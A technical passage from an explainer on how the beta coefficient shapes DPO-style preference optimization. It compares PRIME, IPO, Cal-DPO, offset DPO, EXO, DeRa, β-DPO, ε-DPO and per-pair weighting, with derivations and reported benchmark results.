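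$$-r_o\log\sigma(r_\phi(y)) - (1-r_o)\log\big(1-\sigma(r_\phi(y))\big)$$

where $r_o$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Unlike DPO, this loss judges each answer separately, so no prompt-dependent constant cancels. A reward of zero means a predicted 50% chance of being correct.

Splitting the answer's log-ratio into tokens gives a reward for each token, or process reward, without anyone having to label intermediate steps. The policy's update at token t of answer i depends on an advantage, a measure of how much better the answer did than the alternatives:

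$$A_t^i = \sum_{s\ge t}\gamma^{\,s-t}\big[r_\phi(y_s^i)-b_\phi^i\big] + r_o(y^i)-b_o^i$$

Here γ discounts later tokens, and the baselines $b_\phi^i$ and $b_o^i$ are averages over the other answers to the same prompt.

Beta sets the weight of the process term relative to the outcome term. At PRIME's β = 0.05, a log-ratio of 20 nats adds as much reward as a correct answer does over an incorrect one. Only 2 nats would be needed at β = 0.5. Cui and colleagues set the policy's KL coefficient to zero, so beta does not act as a KL penalty on the policy.

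PRIME's normalization does not remove this dependence. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that PRIME subtracts a leave-one-out baseline but does not divide by a standard deviation. Even dividing the combined advantage by its standard deviation would leave the ratio of the two terms unchanged. Beta would cancel only if each term were normalized separately, and the developer would then have to choose a weight explicitly.

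The scorer's training can partly compensate for a change in beta. If the scorer fitted the outcomes perfectly, its reward would equal the log-odds of being correct, whatever the value of beta, so the log-ratios would shrink as beta grew. But the scorer starts out equal to the reference model and has to keep up with a changing policy. Under AdamW, the first updates move the log-ratios by about the same amount at any ordinary beta, so early process rewards should be roughly proportional to beta.

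PRIME matched the performance of reinforcement learning on outcomes alone with 2.5 times fewer samples, and improved final results by 6.9%. Outcome-only training sets the process term to zero, so the comparison shows that the term helps at β = 0.05 but does not establish that 0.05 is the best weight. The main ablations test other choices, and Cui and colleagues found that updating the scorer during training was essential.

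*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the idea to agents that act in several steps. It computes beta times the log-ratio for each step and uses the policy from before the latest update as the reference model. Because training keeps updating that reference, the same log-ratio can represent a different change early and late, even though beta is constant.

### Fitting the scale on labelled pairs

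When the size of a score matters, the developer can estimate its scale from data instead of inheriting the training beta. Collect labelled pairs that played no part in training, ideally with answers from the same source as those to be scored. Compute each Δ in nats, and choose the factor k that minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma(k\Delta_i)$$

This is logistic regression with one coefficient and no intercept. The policy stays the same, and k replaces beta in the score. Some training methods fix the reward scale in the loss instead, but this procedure works on any saved checkpoint.

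The fit has a positive, finite solution if the mean Δ is above zero and the policy misranks at least one pair. With 500 pairs, margins of about 20 nats and k near 0.05, the standard error of k is about 0.005, or 10%. The estimate depends on the annotators as well as the policy, because noisier labels lower the fitted k.

The two invented policies from the earlier comparison of losses show what fitting can and cannot do. Policy A had margins of 20 nats on nine pairs and −60 on the tenth, while Policy B had margins of 5 and −5.

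| | Fitted k | Loss at fitted k | Predicted certainty | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A, 20-nat pairs | 0.041 | 0.583 (all pairs) | 69% | 100% |
| Policy A, 60-nat pair | 0.041 | 0.583 (all pairs) | 92% | 0% |
| Policy B, all pairs | 0.44 | 0.325 | 90% | 90% |

Policy A has a lower loss than policy B when both use a beta of 0.01, but B predicts the labels better when each policy uses its own best scale. Policy A also remains badly calibrated, meaning its predicted probabilities do not match how often it is right.

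A calibration check on real data needs a second set of labelled pairs. The check groups these pairs by predicted probability and counts how often annotators chose the answer that the model favoured. In a group of 200 pairs where the predictions average 80%, about 80% of the choices should agree, with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Repeating the check separately for pairs in which the model favours the longer answer is worthwhile, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.

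If length does cause errors, the developer can add the length difference to the regression as a second variable. Its coefficient plays the same role as α in DICE, but is fitted to annotators' choices rather than set to make lengths equal. To combine two reward models, the developer can include both log-ratios as variables and fit their weights by regression.

Labelled preferences can't determine every weight, because they don't measure how much a correct proof is worth compared with a more pleasant explanation. Setting the coefficients in RTO and PRIME therefore still requires a decision about that trade-off and a sweep. k also can't supply the missing constant for each prompt. Subtracting the average log-ratio of several sampled answers gives every prompt the same zero point, but the resulting score only compares an answer with the others in the sample.

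Anyone publishing scores should report the raw log-ratios, beta, the reference model, and whether the log-ratios are summed or averaged over tokens, so that readers can fit their own scale.

### Errors that rescaling cannot fix

If the implicit reward prefers the worse of two answers, fitting k can only make the score less confident.

Razin and colleagues compared implicit reward models with explicit ones, which pass the language model's internal representation of an answer through a linear layer that outputs a number. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and trained on UltraFeedback with three seeds each.

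The implicit models tended to be less accurate than the explicit models on ordinary test pairs and on pairs whose answers had been paraphrased or translated. They did as well or better on two mathematics datasets and one programming dataset, so their weakness on unfamiliar inputs is specific to changes of wording.

Razin and colleagues trace it to the way training changes the reward. An explicit model's reward depends mainly on internal representations, which can be similar for answers that mean the same thing, while an implicit model's reward depends more on the exact tokens. Raising the probability of "blue" after "The sky is" takes probability from other tokens, possibly including "azure", so training on one good answer can lower the reward of another that means nearly the same thing.

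They also tested a rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers and not just recognize them. They proved that an implicit model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, so if the reference model's chance of a correct answer is 10⁻²⁰, a correct answer remains extremely unlikely. At β = 0.01, the factor is about 10⁴³, which is too large for the bound to limit the probability much.

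An experiment by Razin and colleagues supports the proof. They trained Pythia-1B to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit one 98.0%, but the implicit model generated no correct cycles.

The DICE experiments seem to point the other way. On 500 pairs of answers generated by Zephyr, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time. An explicit reward model trained on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and one trained on 555,000 preferences 65.6%. But the pairs came from the dataset DICE had built, so each contained the answers that the length-adjusted implicit reward had ranked first and last out of 16. This favoured the implicit reward, because its scores for the two answers were unusually far apart. Its 4.2-point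 lead over the explicit model trained on 555,000 preferences is also only about 1.4 standard errors if the two estimates are treated as independent.

The result still suggests that implicit rewards can be useful for scoring a policy's own answers, which is how DICE uses them. For answers from other models, a developer can test for the weakness that Razin and colleagues found by paraphrasing a sample of held-out answers and checking whether their ranking stays the same. If the ranking often changes, an explicit reward model is probably the better scorer.

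## Giving the KL weight, reward scale and step size separate parameters

A developer who wants to change only the step size, the reward scale or the KL weight has to modify the loss, the optimizer settings or the way the trained model generates text. Ordinary preference labels determine only λ/s, the ratio of KL weight to reward scale, so a second parameter is useful when it acts on the optimizer or when outside information, such as ratings, sets its unit.

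### Changing only the step size

Dividing the DPO loss by β removes the factor of β in front of the gradient. Kruzhilov also subtracts a constant so that the loss starts at zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{norm}}}{\partial\Delta} = -\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

At the start of training, the gradient has size 1/2 for every β. β still affects the final KL because it remains inside the sigmoid. Neither the division nor the constant changes which policy minimizes the loss.

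As β approaches zero, the loss approaches −Δ/2. A pair with a margin of 500 nats then contributes as much to the gradient as a pair with no margin, and only the optimizer settings and the length of training limit how far the policy moves. Kruzhilov trained with this limiting loss under AdamW and found it less stable than any positive β.

With SGD, the normalized loss at learning rate βη gives the same updates as standard DPO at learning rate η. Kruzhilov checked this on UltraFeedback at betas of 0.01 and 0.02, and the validation curves and benchmark scores of each matched pair nearly coincided. On HelpSteer3, a Wilcoxon signed-rank test on eight paired seeds found no significant difference on AlpacaEval or IFEval. With eight pairs, the test can reach p < 0.05 only if at most two seeds go against the trend, so it could miss a small difference. The experiments support the algebra and give no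 reason to expect the normalized loss to produce better models than DPO with a well-chosen learning rate, which Kruzhilov also says.

The normalized loss, which Kruzhilov recommends partly because its values are comparable across betas, is comparable only while βΔ is small, when it is close to −Δ/2. For a policy with Δ = 20 nats on every pair, the normalized loss is −9.50 at β = 0.01, −5.66 at β = 0.1 and −1.39 at β = 0.5. Comparing runs still requires evaluating them all at the same beta.

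Dividing the DPO loss by β has two side effects. In the HelpSteer3 runs, it would change the length of the initial gradient from about 125β to about 125, so a clipping limit of 1.0 would shorten the first steps by a factor of about 125. If the training objective includes another term, such as an ordinary language-modelling loss on the preferred answers, dividing the DPO term by β = 0.1 also multiplies its weight relative to that term by ten. The division is mostly unnecessary under AdamW.

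### Giving every pair the same target

IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed to keep margins finite when labels are unanimous, uses a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With one label per pair, the loss is smallest at Δ = 1/(2β), which is a reward margin of 1/2 at every beta. If a share p of annotators prefers $y_w$, the average loss is smallest at Δ = (2p − 1)/(2β). Beta therefore determines how many nats the policy should move.

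β also determines the step size, but a larger β makes the initial steps smaller, whereas in DPO it makes them larger. The gradient with respect to Δ is 2(Δ − 1/(2β)), which has size 1/β at the start of training, when Δ = 0.

| β | IPO target for Δ (nats) | Initial gradient, IPO | Initial gradient, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 100 | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.25 |

Under SGD, switching from DPO to IPO at β = 0.1 without changing the learning rate makes the first step 200 times larger. The learning rate should be proportional to β for IPO and inversely proportional to β for DPO. Multiplying the IPO loss by β has the same effect as scaling its learning rate by β, and makes the initial gradient 1 at every β. AdamW cancels most of this difference too, unless gradient clipping takes effect.

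Published comparisons differ on whether IPO or DPO performs better. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han et al., 2025) reproduces length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rates from the SimPO paper, in which IPO scores lower than DPO, at 20.3% against 26.8% for Mistral 7B and 35.6% against 40.3% for Llama 3 8B. But *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan et al., 2024) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model solved 27.1% of GSM8K problems after IPO and 21.8% after DPO, compared with 28.1% for the base model.

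### Fixing the reward of each answer

DPO and IPO constrain only the difference between two log-ratios, so both answers can become less likely. Xiao and colleagues add a target for each answer. Writing $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ for the log-ratios of the preferred and rejected answers, their Cal-DPO loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\ell_w-\ell_l) + \left(\ell_w-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2 + \left(\ell_l+\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

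The first term is the DPO loss at β = 1. The squared terms push the log-ratio of the preferred answer towards 1/(2β) and that of the rejected answer towards −1/(2β), which correspond to implicit rewards of 1/2 and −1/2. Beta now appears only in these log-ratio targets.

A little algebra shows how Cal-DPO relates to IPO. The two squared terms add up to

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta-\frac{1}{\beta}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{2}(\ell_w+\ell_l)^2$$

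The first part is a squared loss on the margin, like IPO's but with a target twice as large. The second penalizes the sum of the log-ratios, which neither DPO nor IPO constrains. Two policies for the sky pair both had Δ = 2.0, one with log-ratios of 0.3 and −1.7 and the other with −1.0 and −3.0. The second part of the Cal-DPO loss is 0.98 for the first policy and 8 for the second, so the loss is lower for the policy that made "blue." more likely.

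At small betas, the sigmoid term in Cal-DPO's loss hardly matters. At β = 0.1, the initial gradient with respect to $\ell_w$ has size 10.5, and the sigmoid term contributes only 0.5 of that. Cal-DPO's initial gradient grows roughly as 1/β, as IPO's does.

Xiao and colleagues call a reward calibrated if the log-ratio equals r/β. The exact RLHF optimum has a log-ratio of r/β − log Z(x), so their targets match it only when log Z(x) is zero. For short answers, the targets can be impossible to reach. At β = 0.1 the target for "blue." is 5 nats, but the reference model gives it a log-probability of −1.2, so its log-ratio cannot exceed 1.2. An answer of several hundred tokens has a reference log-probability low enough to allow a log-ratio of 5.

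Training on UltraFeedback gave these scores, in percent:

| | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B before preference training | 28.13 | 2.04 | 3.21 | 58.28 |
| DPO | 21.76 | 1.36 | 10.49 | 61.26 |
| Cal-DPO | 34.87 | 2.42 | 21.72 | 63.23 |

During training, the implicit reward of the preferred answers rose under Cal-DPO and fell below zero under DPO. Adding the same calibration terms to IPO and SLiC also improved their results on dialogue, which suggests the benefit comes from those terms rather than from the particular ranking loss. Xiao and colleagues did not test the margin target and the penalty on the sum separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes. They found that a small beta usually worked better, and that a very large one kept the policy too close to the reference model, as the 1/(2β) target implies.

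### Using ratings to set the margin

Some datasets record how much better one answer is. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use that information to shift the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta-\delta), \qquad \delta = \alpha f(\text{score of } y_w - \text{score of } y_l)$$

Here f is an increasing function and α sets how much the scores affect the offset. With an offset of δ = 2, a pair reaches the middle of the sigmoid at a reward margin of 2 instead of 0. This margin equals 20 nats at β = 0.1 and 4 nats at β = 0.5, so α must change in proportion to β to keep the offset constant in nats.

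The offset also changes the gradient, whose size at the start of training is βσ(δ). For δ = 2 this is 0.88β, compared with 0.5β in DPO, so strongly preferred answers have more influence from the first step. When all labels agree, the loss still has no minimum at any finite margin, because increasing the margin beyond the offset continues to reduce the loss.

Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews and plotted average reward against KL. The Pareto frontier is the set of runs that no other run beats on both measures. Offset DPO runs made up 100%, 66% and 100% of the frontier with 5,000, 7,500 and 10,000 preference pairs. In a similar test on avoiding toxic text, they made up 100%, 100% and 57% with 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 pairs. These shares don't measure how much reward the method gains at a given KL.

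NVIDIA's reward-aware preference optimization, one of the methods behind Nemotron-4 340B, turns the rating difference g into a target probability. Up to a constant, its loss is

$$-\sigma(\eta g)\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) - \big(1-\sigma(\eta g)\big)\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

This is DPO with a soft label, and its minimum is at βΔ = ηg. The target is zero when the two answers have equal ratings, and large but finite when their ratings differ greatly. η converts ratings into the units of the reward margin. Doubling both β and η leaves the target Δ unchanged but sharpens the preference probabilities during training. Unlike offset DPO, this loss penalizes a policy for exceeding its target, so an error in the ratings leads to an error in the policy.

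*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* combines an offset with a scale q that depends on the prompt. It tests two arrangements:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\Delta}{q}-\delta\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta\Delta-\delta}{q}\right)$$

In the first, a larger q raises the reward margin at the middle of the sigmoid from δ to qδ. In the second, that margin stays at δ, and q only controls how sharply the loss changes around it. The scale acts like the label-noise scale s, but has a separate value for each prompt.

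Unlike ordinary labels, a known offset can make such a scale identifiable. The paper proves that exact values of the sigmoid's input in the second loss determine q if and only if the offsets cannot be written as differences between numbers assigned to the answers. Suppose the offsets are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. Assigning 2, 1 and 0 to A, B and C reproduces these offsets, so q remains unknown. If the offset for A over C is 1 instead, no such numbers exist and q has only one possible value.

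A single comparison between two answers never meets this condition, and most prompts in the training data have only one comparison. The method therefore fits a small network that predicts a q between 0.5 and 2 from features of the prompt. It trains this network on the margins of five auxiliary policies, each of which scores only prompts it was not trained on. A high q may reflect either uncertain annotators or errors in the auxiliary policies.

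The strongest version uses the second loss and also divides each log-ratio by answer length. With Llama 3.1 8B trained on HelpSteer3, the results were:

| | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 16.39% |
| Offsets and length normalization, q = 1 | 56.6% | 17.83% |
| Offsets, length normalization and learned q | 65.3% | 21.62% |

The row with q = 1 isolates the learned scale, which seems to account for more than half of the gain. But without length normalization, the learned scale raised the win rate only from 54.8% to 55.8%, well within the uncertainty. Each policy was trained with a single seed, and the confidence intervals reflect only the choice of prompts. The benefit of q needs to be replicated with more seeds before a developer commits to five extra training runs.

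The same experiments also tested offset DPO without a learned scale. On the 800 prompts, it won 51.4% of comparisons with DPO for a 1-billion-parameter model and 52.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model. Both confidence intervals include 50%.

### Separating the KL weight from the reward temperature

EXO, which Haozhe Ji and colleagues introduced in 2024, has one coefficient for the reward and another for the policy. It compares two distributions over a set of sampled answers. The first is a softmax of the rewards divided by $\beta_r$, and the second is a softmax of the policy's log-ratios multiplied by $\beta_\pi$. When the two match,

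$$\beta_\pi\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta_r} + \text{constant}, \qquad \pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/(\beta_r\beta_\pi)}$$

The optimum depends only on the product $\beta_r\beta_\pi$, which is the KL coefficient. If two answers differ in reward by 2, the target preference is 88% with $\beta_r=1$ and $\beta_\pi=0.1$, and practically 100% with the values swapped. The optimal Δ is 20 nats in both cases. Having two coefficients lets a developer choose how soft the targets are without changing the optimum, but it requires a numerical reward. With preference labels alone, a smoothed label replaces the reward distribution and $\beta_r$ disappears.

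Adding an explicit penalty to DPO is another way to weight the KL separately:

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The penalty also applies to answers outside the dataset. With c = 1, the two sky policies that share a DPO loss of 0.598 at β = 0.1 have total losses of 0.66 and 0.80, because their KL divergences differ. However, the policy has to generate answers during training to estimate the KL, which removes much of DPO's simplicity.

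An explicit KL penalty doesn't always produce a finite margin. Consider a case with two possible answers that are equally likely under the reference model, a single preference label, and a penalty weight of c = 0.1. At β = 1, the combined loss has its minimum at Δ ≈ 10 nats. At β = 0.1, it has no finite minimum, because the KL can't exceed ln 2 in this case and the penalty levels off while the DPO loss is still falling. A developer who adds the penalty therefore has both β and c to tune.

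Changing the KL weight after training avoids this interaction. Decoding-time realignment (DeRa), from a 2024 paper by Tianlin Liu and colleagues, raises the ratio between the trained policy and the reference model to a power w:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^w$$

Lee and colleagues restate the formula and prove that if $\pi_\theta$ is optimal for some reward at KL coefficient λ, then $\pi_w$ is optimal for the same reward at λ/w. Setting w to 0 gives the reference model, setting it to 1 gives the trained policy, and setting it to 2 halves the KL coefficient. The formula multiplies every log-ratio margin by w, so the sky pair's Δ of 2.0 becomes 1.0 at w = 0.5 and 4.0 at w = 2.

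Computing this distribution exactly would require summing over all answers, so DeRa mixes the two models' scores for each next token, with weight w on the policy and 1 − w on the reference model. This is an approximation because it normalizes each token without regard to what can follow. Suppose the first token is A or B and the second is x or y, and the reference model gives every choice a probability of one half. The trained policy differs only after A, where it chooses x 90% of the time. At w = 2, the exact formula starts with A 62% of the time because A leads to the best answer, but the token-by-token version still does so 50% of the time.

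DeRa lets a developer test many KL weights with one trained model, but it requires running both the trained model and the reference model for every token. It cannot replace a beta sweep, because a real DPO policy is rarely the exact optimum for the intended reward. Changing w instead gives the optimal policies for whatever implicit reward the first run learned. If that reward overvalues length, w = 2 doubles the effect of that error on the log-ratios. Retraining with half the beta could lead to a different implicit reward.

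### Setting beta or a weight for each pair

DPO's derivation doesn't support a separate KL weight for each pair, although several methods vary beta from pair to pair and their developers often describe this as adjusting the KL penalty. The penalty applies to the policy's whole distribution of answers to a prompt, so two pairs with the same prompt cannot have different KL coefficients in one RLHF objective. Each pair can still have its own label-noise scale $s_i$, which makes its beta $\lambda/s_i$, so noisier labels call for a smaller beta. A larger difference in quality is no reason to change beta, because the reward difference already represents it.

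Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *β-DPO*, set beta from the pair's current reward margin $M_i$, calculated with a base value $\beta_0$:

$$\beta_i = \big[1+\alpha(M_i-M_0)\big]\beta_0$$

$M_0$ is a running average of the margins, and α is between 0 and 1. The rule came from an experiment with Pythia 1.4B in which the best beta depended on the data. When the two answers were close in quality, raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the win rate from 42% to 33%. A higher beta helped when a weaker model had written the rejected answers.

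The rule is meant to make learning from easy pairs more cautious, but it mainly affects difficult ones. With $\beta_0=0.1$, α = 0.5 and $M_0=0$, a pair with Δ = 10 nats gets β = 0.15, which raises its gradient only from 0.0269 to 0.0274. A pair with Δ = −10 gets β = 0.05, and its gradient falls from 0.073 to 0.031. The method thus reduces the influence of pairs whose labels disagree with the policy's ranking. This helps if the labels are wrong, but if they are right, the policy learns less from the pairs it ranks incorrectly.

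Using this rule for individual pairs worked badly. In a mixture with 40% easy pairs, plain DPO had a win rate of 29.2% and the per-pair rule 16.8%. Wu and colleagues therefore average $M_i$ over each batch and use one beta for the whole batch, which gave 34.9%. They also keep only 80% of each batch, favouring pairs with margins near the average. On Anthropic's HH dataset, the win rates of the two parts were:

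| | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2% | 51.5% |
| Batch-level beta only | 27.2% | 55.2% |
| Filtering only | 29.0% | 53.4% |
| Both | 30.2% | 57.1% |

Averaging the margins over a batch leaves little variation in beta. If the margins of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of 64-pair batches have a standard deviation of 0.125, so even at α = 1 beta would typically vary by about 12%. Such a small change in a KL weight probably would not raise the win rate by 3.7 points, and variation between training runs may plausibly explain the gain instead.

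Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that the rule can also make beta negative. This happens when the batch's average margin falls more than 1/α below $M_0$, and the loss then rewards the policy for preferring the rejected answers. When *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins* reran β-DPO on HelpSteer3, it won only 24.5% of comparisons with DPO for the 1-billion-parameter model and 8.7% for the 8-billion one, whose answers were more than twice as long as DPO's. Not every baseline had received a full search for good settings, so these results show only that β-DPO can fail badly without tuning.

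Lee and colleagues choose whether to raise or lower beta for each preference pair by estimating the effect of a small change in either direction. Their method, ε-DPO, uses the DeRa formula to approximate the policy at β/(1+ε) and β/(1−ε). A pair gets the smaller beta if the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one rise as beta falls, and the larger beta if those odds rise with beta. The average beta across the pairs in a batch becomes the starting beta for the next batch.

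With the exact DeRa formula, this test reduces to the sign of Δ, since the log-odds at power w are the reference model's log-odds plus wΔ. The token-by-token version adds a correction. For small ε, the method lowers beta when

$$\Delta > K(y_w)-K(y_l)$$

where K(y) is the sum, over the tokens of an answer, of the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions. Roughly, then, pairs that the policy ranks correctly get a smaller beta and wrongly ranked pairs a larger one. This is the opposite of β-DPO's rule, and Lee and colleagues confirm it by showing that the pairs whose beta would rise have smaller reward margins on average.

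For Llama 3 8B, ε-DPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO and 43.4% for β-DPO. For Mistral 7B, it was 35.6%, compared with 26.8% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge model, ε-DPO beat DPO by 4.1 points with Llama 3 and 0.9 points with Mistral. Small differences are unreliable because the DPO and β-DPO scores come from earlier papers. Wu and colleagues report 21.0% for DPO on Mistral in nominally the same SimPO setup, nearly six points below the 26.8% that Lee and colleagues use.

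He and colleagues fix each pair's beta before training. Three language models rate how large the difference between the answers is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. The pair's beta is 0.03 plus 0.27 times the product of the two ratings. Raising beta for confident labels agrees with $\beta_i=\lambda/s_i$, but raising it for large differences does not. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

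| | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random beta for each pair | 6.02% | 39.35% | 32.02% |
| Combined ratings from all three models | 6.82% | 41.02% | 34.19% |
| Tuned single beta | 7.45% | 41.08% | 34.80% |
| Best rating scheme for each model | 7.55% | 42.15% | 34.19% |

Ratings worked better than random values on all three models, so the information in them seems to help. But the combined ratings, the method's default, never beat a single tuned beta. The last row reports the best of several rating schemes, selected by their scores on the same benchmark, which inflates the result. On Mistral 7B, even the best scheme scored 1.3 points below tuned DPO.

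Rho leaves beta alone and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. A separate reward model first estimates the reward difference h between the preferred and rejected answers. For h above a negative cut-off −τ, the weight is

$$w(h) = \frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)}$$

and below the cut-off it is 1. The coefficient c depends on the size of h. It is above 1 when |h| is less than τ and below 1 when |h| is greater. If the data contain labels in both directions at the frequencies the reward model predicts, the optimum for a pair with a small difference is βΔ = ch, so the policy learns a larger reward margin than the annotators' choices imply.

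With c = 4, a pair has a weight of 1.34 if the reward model scores the labelled winner 1 higher than the loser, and 0.07 if it scores the loser 1 higher. The weight never exceeds 2 for positive h, but it can be close to zero for negative h. The amplification described in Rho therefore consists largely of giving almost no weight to pairs in which the reward model scores the labelled loser slightly higher.

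Rho's formula βΔ = ch does not hold for large differences, because labels that disagree with the reward model then have a weight of 1. With that cut-off, the weighting lowers the optimal reward margin by at most ln 2 (about 0.69). At h = 8 and c = 0.1, the optimal margin is about 7.6, whereas the formula gives 0.8.

The ablation results are consistent with these calculations. Rho trained Qwen2.5 7B to summarize Reddit posts and measured its net win rate, the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses, against the untrained model at several sampling temperatures. Plain DPO scored 42 to 45. Damping only the large differences scored 48 to 52, and amplifying only the small ones scored 80 to 83. The full method had a net win rate of 2 to 11 against β-DPO, with a standard error of at most about 3 on 1,000 prompts.

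### Whether the gains come from the KL weight

Changing a pair's beta changes its influence on training, which could explain the gains without any role for the KL penalty. He et al. prove that giving each pair its own beta is not equivalent to putting a fixed weight on its loss, because the equivalent weight depends on Δ. Their proof does not rule out reweighting in general, since a weight that changes with Δ can reproduce the gradient exactly.

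Rho's ablation is the most direct evidence, because it changes only the weights, keeps beta fixed and still obtains a large gain. The filtering-only runs of Wu and colleagues also improved on DPO without changing beta. The contrast between β-DPO and ε-DPO is harder to interpret. They move beta in opposite directions for similar pairs, yet both report gains over DPO, so assigning the right KL weight to each pair cannot explain both gains.

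One possible explanation for ε-DPO's gains is a gradual change in the overall beta. Suppose ε = 0.01 and 70% of pairs in each batch get the smaller value while the rest get the larger one. The starting beta then shrinks by about 0.4% per step, to about a fifth of its original value after 400 steps. A run with the same falling schedule for every pair would show whether the differences between pairs matter. Lee and colleagues compared win rate and KL for runs at four betas. ε-DPO reached a higher best win rate than DPO and a better trade-off than a method that periodically updates the reference model, but this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the schedule from that of choosing beta for each pair.

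A direct test would be to divide the betas from any of these methods by their average and use the results as fixed loss weights in a run with a single beta. If that run matched the original method at equal KL, the gain would come from emphasizing some pairs over others. None of the four papers reports this test. On the existing evidence, reweighting is the better explanation. A developer who suspects unreliable labels can start with weights or filtering and keep one beta.

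### Choosing a method by its purpose

| Aim | Method | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Keep SGD steps equal in size at every beta | Normalized DPO loss, or a rescaled learning rate | Gradients may exceed the clipping limit; with the normalized loss, the DPO term also gains weight against other loss terms |
| Give every pair a finite margin | IPO | The initial gradient grows as 1/β; strong and weak preferences have the same target |
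| Keep preferred answers from losing probability | Cal-DPO | The initial gradient grows roughly as 1/β; short answers may be unable to reach the target |
| Demand a larger margin for a larger difference in quality | DPO with an offset | Large offsets increase the initial gradient; Δ still has no upper limit |
| Match the margin to a numerical rating | Reward-aware preference optimization | Errors in the ratings carry over to the policy |
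| Allow for prompts with uncertain preferences | Uncertainty-normalized margins | Five extra training runs; the learned scale may reflect other errors |
| Choose softer or sharper reward targets at the same KL weight | EXO with $\beta_r\beta_\pi$ held constant | Needs a numerical reward |
| Penalize drift on answers outside the dataset | Explicit KL term | The policy must generate answers during training; beta still affects the optimum |
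| Change the KL weight after training | DeRa | Two models run for every token; powers above 1 magnify errors in the implicit reward |
| Learn less from doubtful labels | Loss weights or filtering | Correct labels on difficult pairs may also lose influence |
| Vary the assumed label noise by pair | A separate beta for each pair | Changes both the pair's initial influence and the margin at which it fades |
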